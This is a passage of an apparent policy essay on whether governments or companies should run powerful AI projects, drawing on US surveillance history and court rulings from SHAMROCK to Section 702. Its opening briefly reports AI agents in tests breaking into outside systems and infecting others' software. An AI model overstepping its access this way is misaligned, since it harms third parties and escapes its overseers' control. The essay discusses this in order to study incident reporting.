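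Even those figures are a poor measure of severity. Only 40% of the events in the worldwide database had a score on the international scale for nuclear accidents. A small leak and a meltdown would each count as one event, although the meltdown might do thousands of times more damage.

We can't calculate a rate for the AI incidents because the companies haven't published how many tests they ran in which an agent could have reached the internet. Four break-ins would be alarming in 1,000 tests and much less so in ten million. The count also depends on how an incident is defined. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or as 700 misbehaving agents, and Mythos 5's software package as one mistake or 15 infected systems.

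The count probably also leaves out some incidents. A company that checks its logs carefully will find more break-ins than one that doesn't, so it will look more dangerous. OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done until after the victim went public. Other developers may have had similar incidents without noticing them.

The government's record has the same gaps. The advisory committee did its work decades later and could study only the experiments it found evidence of. A list of experiments also doesn't show how often a government programme harms people. The committee's cases come from medicine and weapons research in the 1940s and later, when the rules and the dangers were different. There is also no openly government-run AI project to compare the AI companies with.

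A useful comparison would need one reporting law for every public and private developer, including the government's classified projects. The law would define an incident and require developers to record how much harm each incident did and to publish the number of tests in which an agent had access to outside systems. If classified projects were exempt, a state project could appear safer than a private one only because outsiders weren't allowed to count its accidents.

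## What secret surveillance programmes did and how courts answered

There is no openly government-run AI project to study, so the closest long record of a state holding a powerful information tool is that of electronic surveillance, which the United States has carried out in secret since 1945. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system, unlike a wiretap, can act on information as well as gather it. But officials can use either without their targets usually knowing, and can turn either from foreign enemies to critics at home without building anything new.

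### What a court can decide

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. To search for evidence of a crime, police generally need a warrant from a neutral judge or magistrate. They must show probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence, and the warrant must describe what they may search. In the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan traced the modern definition of a search to *Katz*, a 1967 case involving 18 minutes of recorded telephone calls. Under that definition, police generally carry out a search when they intrude on something a person has tried to keep private, if society accepts the expectation of privacy as reasonable, even if they don't enter the person's property.

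People lose much of this protection when they give information to a company. In 1976 the US Supreme Court held that a bank customer could not object on constitutional grounds when the bank gave investigators his cheques and deposit slips, and in 1979 it applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials. The court reasoned that customers hand over this information voluntarily and take the risk that the company will pass it on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine, and it covers far more information now that companies keep records of almost everything people do.

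Anyone who sues over a programme must also show that it harmed them in particular, a requirement called standing. In 1972 the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by people who said the Army's monitoring of protesters discouraged them from speaking out, because they hadn't shown any specific harm. Secrecy makes standing very hard to prove, since the government holds the evidence of whom it watched.

If judges hold a surveillance programme unconstitutional, Congress can't revive it with an ordinary law, but if they hold only that it exceeded a statute, Congress can rewrite the statute to allow it. Many cases end without any decision on whether the programme was legal.

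### The telegrams

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram. In August 1945 the Army sent two representatives to New York to keep some of that access in peacetime. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, from a Senate investigation in 1975 and 1976, describes how they got it. An official at ITT, one of the three big telegraph companies, refused. A vice-president of Western Union agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the plan illegal. The Army's representatives then suggested to ITT that it wouldn't want to be the only company holding out, and ITT gave in. RCA's president was also willing, once he had heard from the attorney general.

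The companies' lawyers had told them that the operation would be illegal in peacetime. In 1947 the defence secretary assured them that President Truman and the attorney general approved, and that nobody would prosecute them while that administration was in office. Officials repeated the assurance in 1949. The companies apparently never asked for it again, although they kept supplying telegrams until the 1970s.

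The National Security Agency (NSA), which Truman created by secret order in 1952, took over this programme, Operation SHAMROCK. In the programme's last few years, NSA analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month. Nobody obtained a warrant, and the agency never told the companies that it was reading Americans' messages as well as those of foreign governments. SHAMROCK also gives reason to doubt that several independent companies would resist a government better than one would, because ITT refused when the Army first asked but gave in once Western Union had agreed.

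### The watch lists

In the 1960s RCA and ITT began to store telegrams on magnetic tape, so the NSA could sort them by computer and pick out messages to, from or about anyone on a list. The agency already kept lists of mostly foreign names for other departments, and used them to search the telephone and telegraph links it monitored abroad. Some of the early American names belonged to people dealing with Cuba, and the Secret Service supplied others because it wanted to know about threats to the president.

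In October 1967 an Army general asked the NSA whether foreign governments were controlling American peace and Black Power groups. A senior NSA official later called the request unprecedented. By 1973 the agency had put about 1,200 Americans on its civil disturbance list, roughly 950 of them at the FBI's request. Church Committee investigators found no significant foreign control or support of the protesters, and most of the messages the NSA passed on were personal and harmless.

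In 1969 the agency gave this work the code name MINARET and tightened its secrecy. It left its name off the reports and gave them no serial numbers, so they never entered its normal files. It asked some recipients to return or destroy the reports within two weeks, a precaution it didn't take even with its most sensitive foreign intelligence. Its staff seem to have understood that this work was outside their ordinary job.

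Another NSA operation shows how an agency can get around a legal limit by using the powers of a different agency. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau wanted to listen to drug deals made from public telephones in New York but decided that it couldn't legally tap them. It asked the NSA to monitor the international lines that carried the calls. An operation aimed at a few telephone booths ended up covering calls from cities all over the country, because the telephone network routed them through New York. The bureau also gave the NSA the names of 450 Americans.

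The Justice Department came across MINARET in 1973 while checking whether intelligence agencies had eavesdropped on people it was prosecuting. Attorney General Elliot Richardson told the NSA that the lists were of "questionable legality", and the agency stopped using them for Americans. At least two earlier attorneys general and two defence secretaries had known in general terms that the NSA was monitoring Americans, and none had stopped it.

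SHAMROCK ended in May 1975, just as Senate investigators were finding hints of it in another commission's papers. The NSA at first wouldn't confirm that the programme had existed, then offered to tell only two senators about it. On 6 November, Senator Frank Church read his committee's account of the programme in a public session, over the NSA's objection. By then the NSA had assured the committee that it had examined all its documents on the subject, but in March 1976 it produced another file, which a junior employee had been keeping.

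No court ruled on either programme. The committee thought that SHAMROCK appeared to violate the Fourth Amendment, but a Senate committee can't rule on constitutionality. It also warned that no statute expressly prohibited watch lists, so a president could restart them at any time.

### The FBI at home, and the Keith decision

From 1956 to 1971, the FBI's COINTELPRO programmes infiltrated and tried to break up groups the bureau considered subversive, beginning with the Communist Party and later including civil rights groups, antiwar groups and the Ku Klux Klan. Agents sent anonymous letters to start feuds and wreck marriages. The bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, authorised the programmes on his own orders. They became public because burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent its files to newspapers. Hoover ended the programmes within weeks. Some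 targets later won damages, but no court ruled on the legality of the programmes as a whole.

The clearest constitutional ruling of the period was the Supreme Court's 1972 decision in *Keith*, named after the trial judge, which concerned a wiretap in a single case. The government had tapped the calls of a man it accused of bombing a CIA office in Michigan, with the attorney general's approval but no warrant. It argued that the president could do this to protect the country from domestic threats, and cited a clause in a 1968 law about his powers. The Court disagreed. It said that the clause "confers no power" and only left alone whatever power the Constitution already gave him, and it held that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant for wiretaps in domestic security cases. It didn't decide whether the government also needed a warrant when the target was a foreign power or its agent, and the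 NSA's lawyers relied on that gap.

Congress partly filled the gap with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). An agency that wanted to wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence now generally had to persuade a judge on a special court that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. The court met in secret and normally heard only the government's side.

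### STELLARWIND and the dispute of 2004

After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to bypass that court. In a programme code-named STELLARWIND, the agency intercepted some international calls and emails without warrants, and collected records of telephone calls and internet messages in bulk. Its authority was a presidential order, which Bush renewed every few weeks. Until 2004 the attorney general signed each order to certify that it was lawful.

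In early 2004 new lawyers at the Justice Department concluded that they couldn't defend part of the programme. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the next order. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his signature, but he too refused. Bush renewed the programme anyway, and Comey, the FBI's director and several others prepared to resign. Bush backed down and changed the programme. The bulk collection of internet records stopped, but it resumed that summer after the FISA court approved it under a different law.

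This is a good example of officials restraining a president by refusing to cooperate, a check that obedient AI systems might make impossible. But it is a modest example, because the public knew nothing about the dispute, the rest of STELLARWIND continued, and the officials' main objection to the internet records ended when a judge secretly approved collecting them.

The New York Times revealed the NSA's warrantless wiretapping in December 2005. Two trial judges later ruled against the government, the first on constitutional and statutory grounds and the second under FISA alone. Appeals courts overturned both rulings without deciding whether the wiretapping was lawful. In the first case, the journalists, lawyers and academics who sued couldn't prove that the NSA had listened to them, and in the second, the court held that the government was immune from that kind of claim.

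### Everyone's telephone records

The bulk collection of telephone records lasted longer. In 2006 the government moved it from the president's authority to that of the FISA court, under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The court ordered telephone companies to hand over records of most Americans' calls, and renewed its orders about every 90 days. The records included numbers, times and durations but not what people said, and the NSA kept them for five years.

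The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts couldn't know in advance which ones would reveal a plot. An analyst began with a "seed", usually a telephone number with a suspected link to terrorism, and looked up every number in contact with it. For years the rules let the analyst repeat this step twice more. If each number has 100 contacts and none overlap, a search from one seed reaches 100 numbers in the first step, another 10,000 in the second and another million in the third.

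Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the FISA court's orders, and the Guardian published its story on 5 June 2013. The court had been approving the programme for seven years, but none of its judges wrote a full opinion explaining why the programme was legal until that August.

The courts that took up the programme in public reached different conclusions:

- In *Klayman v. Obama*, in December 2013, a federal trial judge, Richard Leon, found that the programme was probably unconstitutional. He thought the 1979 ruling on dialled numbers was a poor guide to a database of everyone's calls. He suspended his order during the appeal, and in 2015 an appeals court set it aside because the plaintiffs hadn't adequately shown that the NSA had taken their own records.
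- In *ACLU v. Clapper*, another trial judge upheld the programme 11 days after Leon's decision. The American Civil Liberties Union could establish standing because the leaked order covered its own telephone company. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme exceeded Section 215, since "relevant" couldn't stretch to everybody's records. It didn't decide the constitutional question.
- In *United States v. Moalin*, in 2020, an appeals court held that the programme had violated FISA, of which Section 215 was a part. The case concerned a San Diego taxi driver, Basaaly Moalin, who had been sending money to a Somali terrorist group. The judges suspected that the programme was unconstitutional too, but said that they didn't need to decide, because the telephone records had made no difference to the evidence at his trial. His conviction stood.

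Two appeals courts held that bulk collection went beyond what a statute allowed, but no appeals court held it unconstitutional. The second ruling came five years after Congress had ended the programme and let a narrower one replace it.

The most thorough review came from outside the courts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, concluded in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) that the programme had no viable basis in Section 215 and should end. The board also pointed out that another statute allowed telephone companies to give customers' records to the government only in listed circumstances, which did not include Section 215 orders.

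The board had access to classified documents and briefings but couldn't find "a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. According to Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* (2014), Leon and a task force appointed by President Obama had also found the records of very little use.

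Two of the board's five members dissented from parts of the report. A surveillance programme can help without stopping an attack by itself, for instance by showing that a suspect abroad has no contacts in America, so investigators can look elsewhere. That defence is reasonable for a cheap, narrow programme but much weaker for one that collected most Americans' calls for years, especially since officials could use classified evidence and had every reason to show the board their best cases.

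### How secrecy delayed the courts

| Programme | Began | Became public | Result in the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | Never decided |
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | Never decided as a whole |
| MINARET (civil disturbance list) | 1967 | 1975 | Never decided |
| STELLARWIND wiretapping | 2001 | 2005 | Two rulings against it, both overturned |
| Bulk telephone records | 2001 | 2013 | Exceeded a statute |

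These programmes stayed secret for between four and 30 years, and people couldn't challenge them in court until they knew about them. In 2006 a newspaper described the collection of telephone records, but the government didn't confirm it. Even after a programme was exposed, plaintiffs needed proof that the government had collected their own information. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a separate programme, under Section 702 of FISA, because the plaintiffs could only guess that the NSA would intercept their calls. Four months later, Snowden leaked the document the ACLU needed for its case about telephone records.

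Delay also limits what a ruling can achieve. SHAMROCK had stopped before the public heard of it, so a judge had nothing left to prohibit. Moalin had spent years in prison before an appeals court agreed that the government had broken the law. The same could happen with a secret government AI project. A court that took ten years to reach its first decision would be examining systems that the project had long since replaced.

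### Phones that record where people go

Courts have ruled on surveillance faster in ordinary criminal cases, because prosecutors have to reveal much of their evidence. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a series of robberies got seven days of a suspect's location records from his mobile phone company without a warrant. The justices held that this was a search. They said the third-party doctrine didn't apply, because location records reveal far more than dialled numbers do and people need a phone to take part in modern life.

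*Chatrie*, which the Court decided on 29 June 2026, took this further. A man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, and the police had no suspect. They got a warrant requiring Google to search its location records for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Google produced anonymous data on 19 people. The police chose nine for a closer look, then asked for the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

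The government argued that obtaining only two hours of location data did not count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments, six to three. Kagan wrote that even a short record can show who visited a psychiatrist or attended a political rally. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves agreeing to some service, so if agreement removed their protection, they would have very little left. She compared the location record to a private journal stored on a company's servers.

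The justices left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Chatrie may gain nothing from his victory, because judges can admit evidence from an unlawful search if the police reasonably relied on a warrant. The trial judge admitted the evidence on that basis. Fritze (2026), in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*, quotes Justice Samuel Alito's complaint in dissent that "not one iota" of the opinion would affect the outcome of the case. Alito has a point about Chatrie, but future investigators will need a warrant, and that probably matters more than the outcome of one robbery case.

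*Chatrie* leaves the older rule in place for other records. The justices distinguished location data from dialled numbers and bank records, so the government could still cite the 1979 decision to defend a bulk telephone programme. Fallon, a lawyer who writes about data privacy, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had recently found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. Conversations with an AI model seem closer to the emails and documents that Kagan described as a user's own, but a government lawyer could still compare the conversations to searches.

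### Buying the records instead

*Chatrie* was about data that police demand from a company. Many phone apps collect the same kind of data and sell it to brokers, who sell it to advertisers and, in some cases, to government agencies. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. The NSA acknowledged in a letter made public in January 2024 that it bought some records of Americans' internet use. That April the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

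The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether the government may buy location data without a warrant. Officials have a fair argument that it may. If an advertiser or a foreign spy can buy a list of phones that visited an army base, it seems odd to forbid only the American government to buy it. A purchase also doesn't force a company to hand over its records, as a warrant does. But Kagan's reasoning started from what the phone's owner could reasonably expect, and that expectation is the same whether the government buys the data or gets it by court order. Similarly, a landlord can't sell the police permission to search a tenant's flat.

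Secrecy also makes this hard to settle. A prosecutor who relies on a warrant usually has to disclose it. But an agency may use purchased data only to decide whom to investigate and then gather other evidence for the trial, so the defendant might never learn that purchased data prompted the investigation.

### When analysts' time no longer runs out

Many of the legal limits on surveillance come from a time when watching people was expensive. In *Carpenter*, the justices quoted an earlier opinion by Alito that said following a suspect for a long time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". People could expect the police not to record their every movement mainly because no police force could afford to, so courts had less need to rule on such tracking.

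At one minute each, reading SHAMROCK's 150,000 telegrams a month would take analysts 2,500 hours, the full-time work of about 16 people. If the telegrams averaged 50 words, they would contain 7.5 million words in total. At an illustrative price of $2 per million words, an AI model could read them all for $15. Even if it cost a hundred times as much, $1,500 a month would give an agency little reason to choose its targets carefully.

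Police use of geofence warrants grew quickly once officers found that they could search a place by computer. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. The computer scientist Jason Hong expects a large fall in costs to increase use in this way. Jacobs quotes him in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant* as saying that law enforcement "might be more prone to use it all the time".

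Automation also lets agencies follow up on far more false alarms. Suppose 3,000 people in a country of 300 million are planning serious violence, and a program that scans everyone's messages correctly classifies 99% of the plotters and 99% of everyone else. It flags 2,970 plotters and about three million innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Human analysts could not investigate three million people, so the result would be nearly useless to them. With AI, an agency could open a file on all of them, read their messages, study their friends and rank them by suspicion, even though the scan would be no more accurate.

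Existing safeguards often depend on a person being involved. In the 1970s the Church Committee compared NSA interception to a vacuum cleaner that picked up everything on a line. The agency's main protection for Americans came after collection, when an analyst decided whether a message met a legitimate need and almost always removed American names before passing it on. If an AI model reads every message and passes on only a score, it isn't clear when that protection should apply. Officials have argued that just storing a telephone record does little harm until someone looks at it. An agency could make a similar argument about messages that no person reads, even if the score put someone on a watch list.

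*Chatrie* helps somewhat here, because the majority worried that the government could search everyone's movements, even if it chose to look at only a few hours. The privacy scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson told reporters that the decision could support arguments for requiring warrants for other mass surveillance, such as networks of street cameras.

AI could also make surveillance less intrusive. A program could check millions of records for one suspect's number, show a human investigator only the matches, and log every search for a court to inspect. The three-step geofence search worked a little like this, since Google withheld names until the last step. But a government would have to choose to build its system this way, and outsiders would need a way to check that it had.

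### Whether public institutions correct themselves

Defenders of state control can find this history reassuring. Senators exposed SHAMROCK, and Congress passed FISA. Richardson stopped the watch lists before the public knew about them, and Comey and his colleagues forced changes to STELLARWIND. The government's oversight board called for an end to the bulk telephone programme, Congress ended it, and the Supreme Court has twice limited the third-party doctrine. Few governments have published as much about their own misconduct. A private company has no opposition party with the power to demand its files, and the telegraph companies did nothing to expose SHAMROCK in the 30 years it ran.

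The argument is strongest for what happens after a programme is exposed, but exposure often depended on someone breaking the rules. COINTELPRO became public through a burglary, and STELLARWIND and the telephone programme through leaks. The institutions meant to find such programmes were sometimes not operating. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, while the NSA was collecting most Americans' call records. Its first full-time chairman as an independent agency took office a week before the Guardian reported the collection.

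Reform was also slow. A year after the board's report, according to Common Dreams (2015), the board still listed its first recommendation, to end the bulk telephone programme, as "not implemented". The record is biased in the government's favour because it includes only programmes that people discovered. Nobody can say what share of abuses American institutions correct without knowing how many remain secret.

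Correcting abuses also depends on the evidence surviving. The NSA kept its watch-list reports for only five years, so by the time the senators asked, it had destroyed everything from 1967 to the autumn of 1969. A government AI project could delete its records much sooner, and its systems might produce too many to keep by default. A law creating such a project should set how long it must preserve its logs and require it to give a copy to a body outside its control.

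## Whether surveillance reforms were bad compromises

Once a surveillance programme became public, some politicians wanted to end it, others wanted to keep it, and they usually compromised. Four American decisions between 2000 and 2026 help to test whether such compromises do worse than either side's own plan. A compromise counts as bad here only if it fails at something both sides want. Intelligence agencies and privacy advocates disagree about how much intrusion is worthwhile, but both want to catch terrorists and spies, and both would rather leave innocent people alone and avoid paying for something useless.

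### Trailblazer and ThinThread

By the late 1990s, the NSA was collecting far more digital traffic than its analysts could read. A small in-house team built ThinThread, a program to sort the traffic. Managers preferred Trailblazer, a much larger system that contractors would assemble mostly from commercial technology. The agency's director signed Trailblazer's charter in March 2000, and the system was due to start working in the 2009 fiscal year.

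ThinThread's designers said it automatically encrypted anything that identified an American. An analyst could see that two unnamed people had been in contact with the same suspect, but would need legal authority to learn who they were. A lawyer for several of the NSA's critics wrote in Daily Kos that ThinThread was also cheaper than Trailblazer and was ready before the attacks of September 2001. Her clients had an interest in this version of events.

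Three former NSA officials and a former congressional staff member complained to the Department of Defense Inspector General. The resulting audit, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER And THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), is heavily censored but lists their allegations, including that the NSA had ignored solutions to urgent national security needs. The auditors' own conclusions were more cautious. According to POGO's *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste*, they found that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that couldn't fully exploit the available information, and that the NSA might be developing a less capable system for the long term.

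The auditors also cited a July 2001 study, ordered by the House intelligence committee, that called Trailblazer "poorly executed". Many of the people the auditors interviewed asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals from managers. The NSA's managers replied that the draft left out significant information and contained misleading statements. The agency's director said leading experts had reviewed its choices. But the NSA eventually abandoned Trailblazer, which the Associated Press (2011) described as a failed $1 billion project.

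It is much less clear that ThinThread would have succeeded. A March 2002 assessment listed work to finish before deployment, including basic documentation for users and technicians. The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) notes that nobody ever settled which system would have been better. The audit doesn't settle the privacy question either, because, as emptywheel's blog post *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread and Trailblazer* points out, privacy protections don't seem to have been a significant part of the review. The official evidence therefore supports the complaint about waste much better than the complaint about privacy.

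According to The Intercept, the NSA later used some of ThinThread's analytical tools in STELLARWIND, the secret programme that President Bush authorised after the attacks, but left out the privacy protections.

Both shared aims suffered, since the agency spent heavily on a system that failed and Americans lost a possible safeguard. But this was hardly a compromise, because no privacy advocate took part in the decision and the NSA's managers gave up nothing to win anyone's consent. They made a bad choice in secret, and their critics had few safe ways to object. In 2007 the FBI raided the homes of the people who had complained to the inspector general. An agency with complete control of an AI project could make the same mistake without any political bargaining.

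### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called Total Information Awareness. Its researchers wanted to help analysts search many databases at once for signs that someone was planning an attack, such as an unusual combination of travel, purchases and telephone calls. Privacy advocates feared that the government would end up searching everyone's records without grounds for suspicion. DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness in 2003, but most of their concerns remained.

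The programme also paid for research on privacy. One idea was a device between the analyst and the data that would hide people's names, check what the analyst was allowed to see, and log each search in a record the analyst couldn't alter. It resembled the protections that ThinThread's designers described. But DARPA was still developing it, and nobody knew whether it would work on real databases.

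Three senators asked whether DARPA had built enough safeguards into its Terrorism Information Awareness programme. The Pentagon's auditors answered in December 2003 with the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003). By then Congress had already closed the programme through a defence spending law, just as it had acted on Yucca Mountain before the comparison there was finished.

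The law, which looked like a victory for privacy advocates, exempted counterterrorism tools aimed at foreign intelligence and left the details to a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two central parts of the programme had moved to a research office based at the NSA. One was the prototype meant to join the tools together, now code-named Basketball. The other, Topsail, continued work on software to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks. The privacy research did not continue with them.

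DARPA's full plan was a powerful search system with safeguards, which Congress and the press could at least debate, while the advocates wanted no such system. The compromise let some of the tools survive in secret, without research into protecting the people whose records they might search. That could be worse for privacy than either plan. The agencies did better because they kept some of the research they wanted, though they lost the chance to test a complete system openly.

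Of the four cases, this one looks most like a worst-of-both-worlds compromise, but there are good reasons to doubt that it was one. Analytical software without access to Americans' records would intrude less than the full programme, and nobody outside the government knows what data the surviving projects used. DARPA might also have failed to make the privacy device work, or an intelligence agency might have switched it off later. The bargain still made these questions harder to answer, because it moved the tools into a classified budget and ended the safeguards.

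### Phone records after 2015

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep access to the records, and privacy advocates wanted the collection to stop. Congress left the records with the telephone companies. With a court's approval, the NSA could still send a company a number linked to terrorism and receive the records of everyone in contact with that number, and then of everyone in contact with those people.

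The old programme had for years allowed three such steps, so two looked like a large cut. If each number again has 100 separate contacts, two steps from 11 targets reach about 111,000 numbers. In practice the collection was much larger. FCW reported that the government obtained more than 434 million call records from 11 targets in 2018, though some were duplicates. The records collected between late May and the end of the year involved about 19.4 million different telephone numbers, according to POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*.

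POGO notes that some records may have come from orders issued before 2018, so the number of targets was probably higher than 11. A bank or an airline also has far more than 100 contacts, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the new programme was much smaller than the old one, in which a single order to a large telephone company could cover more than 100 million people.

The compromise also caused a new technical problem, because the companies kept these records to run their businesses and the NSA had trouble using them for intelligence. In June 2018 the agency announced that it was deleting records it had collected since 2015, because some companies had sent it data it had no right to receive and it couldn't reliably separate that data from the rest. Two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wrote in the board's 2020 report that the NSA worked hard to fix such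 errors but they kept coming back.

By their account, the programme cost more than $100 million over three years. Two other members noted that it had produced only 15 intelligence reports, at more than $6.6 million each. Only two of those reports gave the FBI information it didn't already have, so the programme cost more than $50 million for each of the two. A report that confirms what the FBI knows can still be useful, but it would have to be very useful to justify costing millions of dollars.

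The NSA stopped collecting the records, deleted those it held and took the equipment out of service. In August 2019 the director of national intelligence told senators about the suspension. The Trump administration still asked Congress to renew the authority permanently, in case the NSA needed it again. Leaders in both parties preferred to end the authority, and it expired in March 2020.

The compromise was worse than ending the collection in 2015, as one side wanted, because it was clearly worse for privacy and wasted a lot of money for very little intelligence. It was better than continuing bulk collection, as the other side wanted, because it protected privacy more and probably gave up little security. The oversight board had found the old programme of little use, and the programme would probably have become even less useful as people moved away from ordinary telephone calls.

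The USA FREEDOM Act also made the mistake fairly easy to correct. Congress had given the authority an expiry date and the oversight board could count the programme's results, so officials who wanted to renew it had to defend a programme that had produced almost no results. Without the expiry date, the unused power might still be law.

### The warrant dispute over Section 702

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants. Each year the government asks the surveillance court to approve the kinds of information it will collect and the rules for handling it. It can then require American communications companies to hand over messages to and from the people it targets. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap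 plan* (2026) reports nearly 350,000 targets a year.

If a foreign target writes to an American, the American's side of the conversation goes into the same database. The FBI can then search the database for that American by name, email address or telephone number, without asking a judge. Members of Congress disagree about these searches for Americans, though few object to collecting the foreigner's messages.

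Former NSA general counsel Stewart Baker argues against requiring a separate warrant to search the messages because the government has already collected them lawfully. Officials also say that a warrant requirement would slow urgent work. For example, the FBI may want to search the messages for information about a foreign hacker's victim in order to warn them, but have no reason to suspect that the victim committed a crime. That is a good reason for an exception, but it doesn't explain why agents need the same freedom to search for information about a protester.

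The pseudonymous newsletter writer Locke Step defends a warrant requirement in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* because an agent who applies for a warrant has to swear to facts that somebody can check later. Opponents point out that the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, went before a judge and still contained 17 significant errors and omissions. Locke Step replies that investigators could find those errors because there were sworn documents to examine, whereas an ordinary search of the database leaves only a log entry.

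The FBI's record gave the reformers a strong case. In an April 2022 opinion, the surveillance court reported that the FBI had made more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches for people arrested during the George Floyd protests and in connection with the attack on the Capitol, and for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

In 2024, the reformers' amendment to require warrants failed in the House on a tied vote. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years without a general warrant requirement, so the agencies kept the power they cared about most. Privacy advocates got new procedural rules, which required FBI staff to obtain approval and write a justification for searches about Americans, and to keep records of them. The same law widened the range of companies that the government could order to help.

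A court ruling made public after the 2024 renewal gave the advocates some support. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, an appeals court held in 2019 that searching the database for a person in the United States had to be judged separately under the Fourth Amendment, and sent the case back to the trial court. A federal judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI's warrantless searches for one resident's messages had violated the amendment, but still allowed the evidence. The Brooklyn ruling doesn't bind other courts, so Congress still has to decide whether to require warrants nationally.

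### Why the FBI's searches fell

The strongest evidence that partial reform can work is the fall in the FBI's reported searches for Americans, from millions in 2021 to thousands in 2024. This happened without a general warrant requirement. In 2026 officials still described Section 702 as critical to stopping terrorists, spies and hackers, which suggests that the searches the FBI gave up weren't essential to the programme.

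The reported fall in searches is somewhat larger than the real one. A single investigation of foreign hackers accounted for a large share of the 2021 total. The government also began counting repeated searches for the same person only once. But the drop was far too large for those two things to explain all of it.

Most of it also came before the 2024 law. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its system so that staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which the software had previously included by default. The FBI also began requiring a lawyer to approve large batches of searches. These simple changes probably did more than anything Congress negotiated, though the surveillance court's criticism and the approaching renewal of Section 702 gave the FBI good reason to make them.

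The surveillance court has raised doubts about whether the FBI counts every search. In an opinion dated 17 March 2026, which the government has kept secret, the court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts get around the 2024 rules by narrowing the results of a broader search to one American's messages. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the court decided that this narrowing was itself a search of that person and ordered the government to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department reportedly appealed.

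Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, argues that because staff didn't log these filtered searches, nobody audited them or included them in the annual count. It isn't clear how many there were, so they might account for a little or a lot of the apparent fall in that count. New rules can also make this kind of problem worse. If a recorded search needs a lawyer's approval and a filter doesn't, busy analysts have a reason to use the filter.

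Missing searches would also make the government's compliance figures misleading. In March 2026 the government reported that 98.9% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules. Suppose the FBI logs 5,000 searches, of which 4,945 comply. If its staff ran another 5,000 searches outside the rules and didn't log them, the true rate would be about 49%, but the published rate would still be 98.9%. The Justice Department's inspector general had found a rate of 98.6% for the year to April 2025. He also found that the FBI's auditing office was short of staff, and he couldn't conclude that its problems were "entirely in the past".

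The reforms probably reduced intrusion a great deal, because the changes of 2021 and 2022 removed whole categories of careless searches. The later part of the drop in searches is harder to trust. Publishing the court's opinion, with the number of filtered searches, would help settle this. Federal law required the government to release the opinion or a summary by 13 September, but it hadn't done so when two senators complained in late October.

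### The deadline of April 2026

When Section 702 came up for renewal in April 2026, President Trump wanted another 18 months with no changes. Some Republicans refused to support a renewal without more protection for Americans' privacy, and most Democrats opposed it too. After midnight on 17 April, House leaders tried a five-year version with modest changes and then Trump's version. Both failed, and the House agreed only to a short extension.

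| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Five years, with modest changes | Blocked in the House |
| 17 April | 18 months, without changes | Blocked in the House |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | Passed both houses |
| 29 April | Three years, with tighter rules but no warrant | Passed the House, 235 to 191 |
| 30 April | 45-day extension | Passed both houses |
| 5 June | Senate vote on taking up the three-year bill | Failed, 47 to 52 |
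| 11 June | Extension of about three weeks | Failed in the House, 198 to 218 |

The three-year bill was a fairly ordinary compromise on surveillance. FBI lawyers would have had to approve searches for Americans, the director of national intelligence's office would have reviewed them, and anyone who deliberately misused the system could have gone to prison for up to five years. To win over reluctant Republicans, House Speaker Mike Johnson added an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. Unrelated additions can help a bargain pass, and this one helped in the House, but it also contributed to the bill's failure in the Senate, where the Republican leader had repeatedly warned that the ban wouldn't pass.

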